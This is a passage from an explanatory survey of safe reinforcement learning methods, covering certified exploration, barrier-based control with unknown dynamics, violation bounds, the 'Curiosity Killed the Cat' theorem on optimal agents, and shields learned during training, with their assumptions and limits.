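The agent then explores with random variations on its certified policy. If none of the actions it samples can be certified, it follows the certified policy instead. The new data improve the model, which allows a larger certified region and a better policy. The cycle then repeats.

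In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the method had no violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds before earning a decent reward. Even on a simple pendulum, methods that learnt about safety from recorded violations had at least 80 unsafe runs.

The method needs no equations in advance, but the designer must provide the safe starting policy and the set of unsafe states. The same action in the same state must always have the same result. The learned model must also be *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted range for the next state always contains the actual state. This is the same requirement as conformance, but here a neural network has to meet it by learning from data.

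Luo and Ma say they don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole procedure. Their search may miss a state where the certificate fails, and the network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong.

### Knowing only how the controls act

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, do have a proof, and they need very little data. They describe the system as

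ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the control. The *drift* f is what the system does by itself. The designer doesn't have to know it, as long as it is bounded and doesn't jump.

Suppose a boat is drifting towards a wall in an unknown current, and its throttle changes its speed directly. If the controller has only the boat's position, it cannot guarantee that the boat will stay off the wall, because whatever the throttle setting, the current could be strong enough to overcome it. Ray and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a controller with only a single sample, even if g is known exactly.

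A single recent observation changes this. Suppose that a moment ago the throttle was at 1 and the boat was approaching the wall at 0.3 metres per second. Each unit of throttle is known to add between 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second away from the wall. Moving away at 0.05 requires a change of 0.35, so raising the throttle by 3.5 units is enough even if each unit adds only 0.1. If each unit adds 0.2, the boat moves away at 0.4. The controller doesn't need to calculate the current, because the boat's recent motion already includes the current's effect.

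Doing without a model of the drift requires demanding assumptions. The designer must know the directions in which the controls push the state, and upper and lower limits on how strongly they push it. She also needs a smooth barrier function that describes the safe set, and accurate readings of the state and its rate of change. The controls must also be able to push every part of the state directly. This last requirement excludes the car with the braking rule, because its pedals change its speed directly but its position only through its speed.

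The machine must also be able to make the correction. If the boat's throttle goes no higher than 3, the boat may still be approaching the wall at 0.1 metres per second. Ray and colleagues suggest starting the correction further from the boundary when the controls are limited, but this can't help if the current is stronger than the engine.

### When nothing is known

An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can't avoid dangers it has never seen, but it may be able to learn about them without too many safety violations. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, bound these violations for an agent with finitely many states and no list of safe actions. The agent starts by treating every action as safe and removes actions as it discovers where they lead.

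In an environment with S states, the total violation over T steps grows roughly as √(ST). A hundred times as many steps brings about ten times the violation, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in S and T in general. If every unsafe state is worse than the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total stays below a limit that hardly depends on T. These results assume that each episode begins afresh, so the agent survives its mistakes.

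In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that may not survive. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this definition, since it has no better option from there.

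"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent either causes it or eventually loses the ability to cause it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to bring about its destruction, which the paper calls being "incapacitated".

To be optimal in every possible environment, an agent can never stop experimenting. If it gave up on some course of action for good, there would be another possible environment, identical in everything the agent had seen, in which that action would now bring the highest reward forever, and the agent would miss it. It therefore has to keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about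 0.7 per cent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem applies to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance and is certain to approach optimal performance in whichever one it faces. The real environment must also satisfy the *No Heaven* assumption, which means that no course of action leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. This assumption is needed because an agent that had found such a course could stop looking for anything better.

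A restricted agent avoids the dilemma by giving up the guarantee of optimality, since it never tries the forbidden actions. Being "incapacitated" can also be harmless. A drone counts as incapacitated in this sense if a shield makes it unable to crash, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can't be sure of eventually performing optimally in every possible world and also remain both safe and capable in a dangerous one, but it doesn't show that restricted agents are bound to fail.

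An agent called Mentee leaves its exploration to a mentor. It hands over control when it expects to learn a lot, and does so less and less often. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee relies on the mentor's knowledge instead of a model, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

### Learning the restriction during training

Several papers from 2026 describe methods that learn the restriction while the agent learns its task. The designer then has to know less beforehand, but the agent must act before the estimate of the restriction is accurate.

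*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Knowing the possible transitions is enough to compute an absolute shield like the drone's, so learning the probabilities is useful mainly when such a shield would block too many actions.

At first, the cautious version of this shield has such wide probability ranges that almost every action seems too risky. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best. This lets the agent keep acting but puts no limit on the true risk.

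The agent also bypasses the shield on purpose at 5 per cent of steps, when it takes a random action chosen from all actions, including the blocked ones. Without these steps, a cautious shield would keep blocking actions for which there is little data, and the agent would never collect the data that might show them to be safe. The random steps expose the agent to some unshielded risk throughout training, however good the estimate becomes.

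By default, the shield was set to allow at most a 5 per cent risk over the next 100 steps. After training, 0 to 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe in four of the five test tasks, and 8.3 per cent were unsafe in the fifth, which involved avoiding another aircraft. In a task with a risky road 100 steps long, the final policy was unsafe in about 40 per cent of episodes when the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, and in none when it looked at least 100 steps ahead. The designer therefore also needs to know how far ahead a danger may be.

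*RECREG* describes three versions of its method, which differ in what the designer knows about the transition probabilities.

| Version | How it judges an action | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | With the true probabilities | At the first step |
| Model-based | With probabilities estimated from counts | Once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Model-free | With a learned estimate of the risk | Only in the limit, as learning converges |

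For the model-based version, the number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × S × log(AS/δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, ε′ is the allowed error in the risk and δ is the allowed probability that the estimate is wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 20, and both ε′ and δ at 1 per cent, this expression comes to about 4 billion. The true requirement may differ by a constant factor, and in practice far less data may be enough. The larger problem is that "every action in every state" includes the ones that lead over the edge. The guarantee begins only after the agent has taken the very risks that the restriction was meant to prevent.

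In most of its tests on small environments, *RECREG* met the required level of safety over the last 100 episodes of training. These results don't cover the early episodes, when the estimates were least accurate.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe region from data, and the estimate is meant to be conservative. The method looks for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The designer must supply a starting set and a list of *features*, which are numbers that describe each state and action. The transition probabilities must be a weighted sum of these features, but the weights need not be known because the method estimates them.

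The method accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates, so with little data it certifies few states or none. If the features are right, poor data therefore mainly restrict what the agent can do. This is better than allowing actions whose risk is unknown, but it makes the starting set essential, because the agent has to rely on it until more data arrive.

The proof covers a set chosen in advance and checked with independent data. In practice, the agent would use the same data to find the set and check it, then update the shield repeatedly during training, which gives an unsafe set many chances to pass by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe the online version as a practical template that needs a further argument before anyone can call it certified. They also compare their approach with five other families of methods, all of which require the designer to supply something beforehand,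 such as a recovery policy, a cost for each violation, a safe starting set or part of a model.
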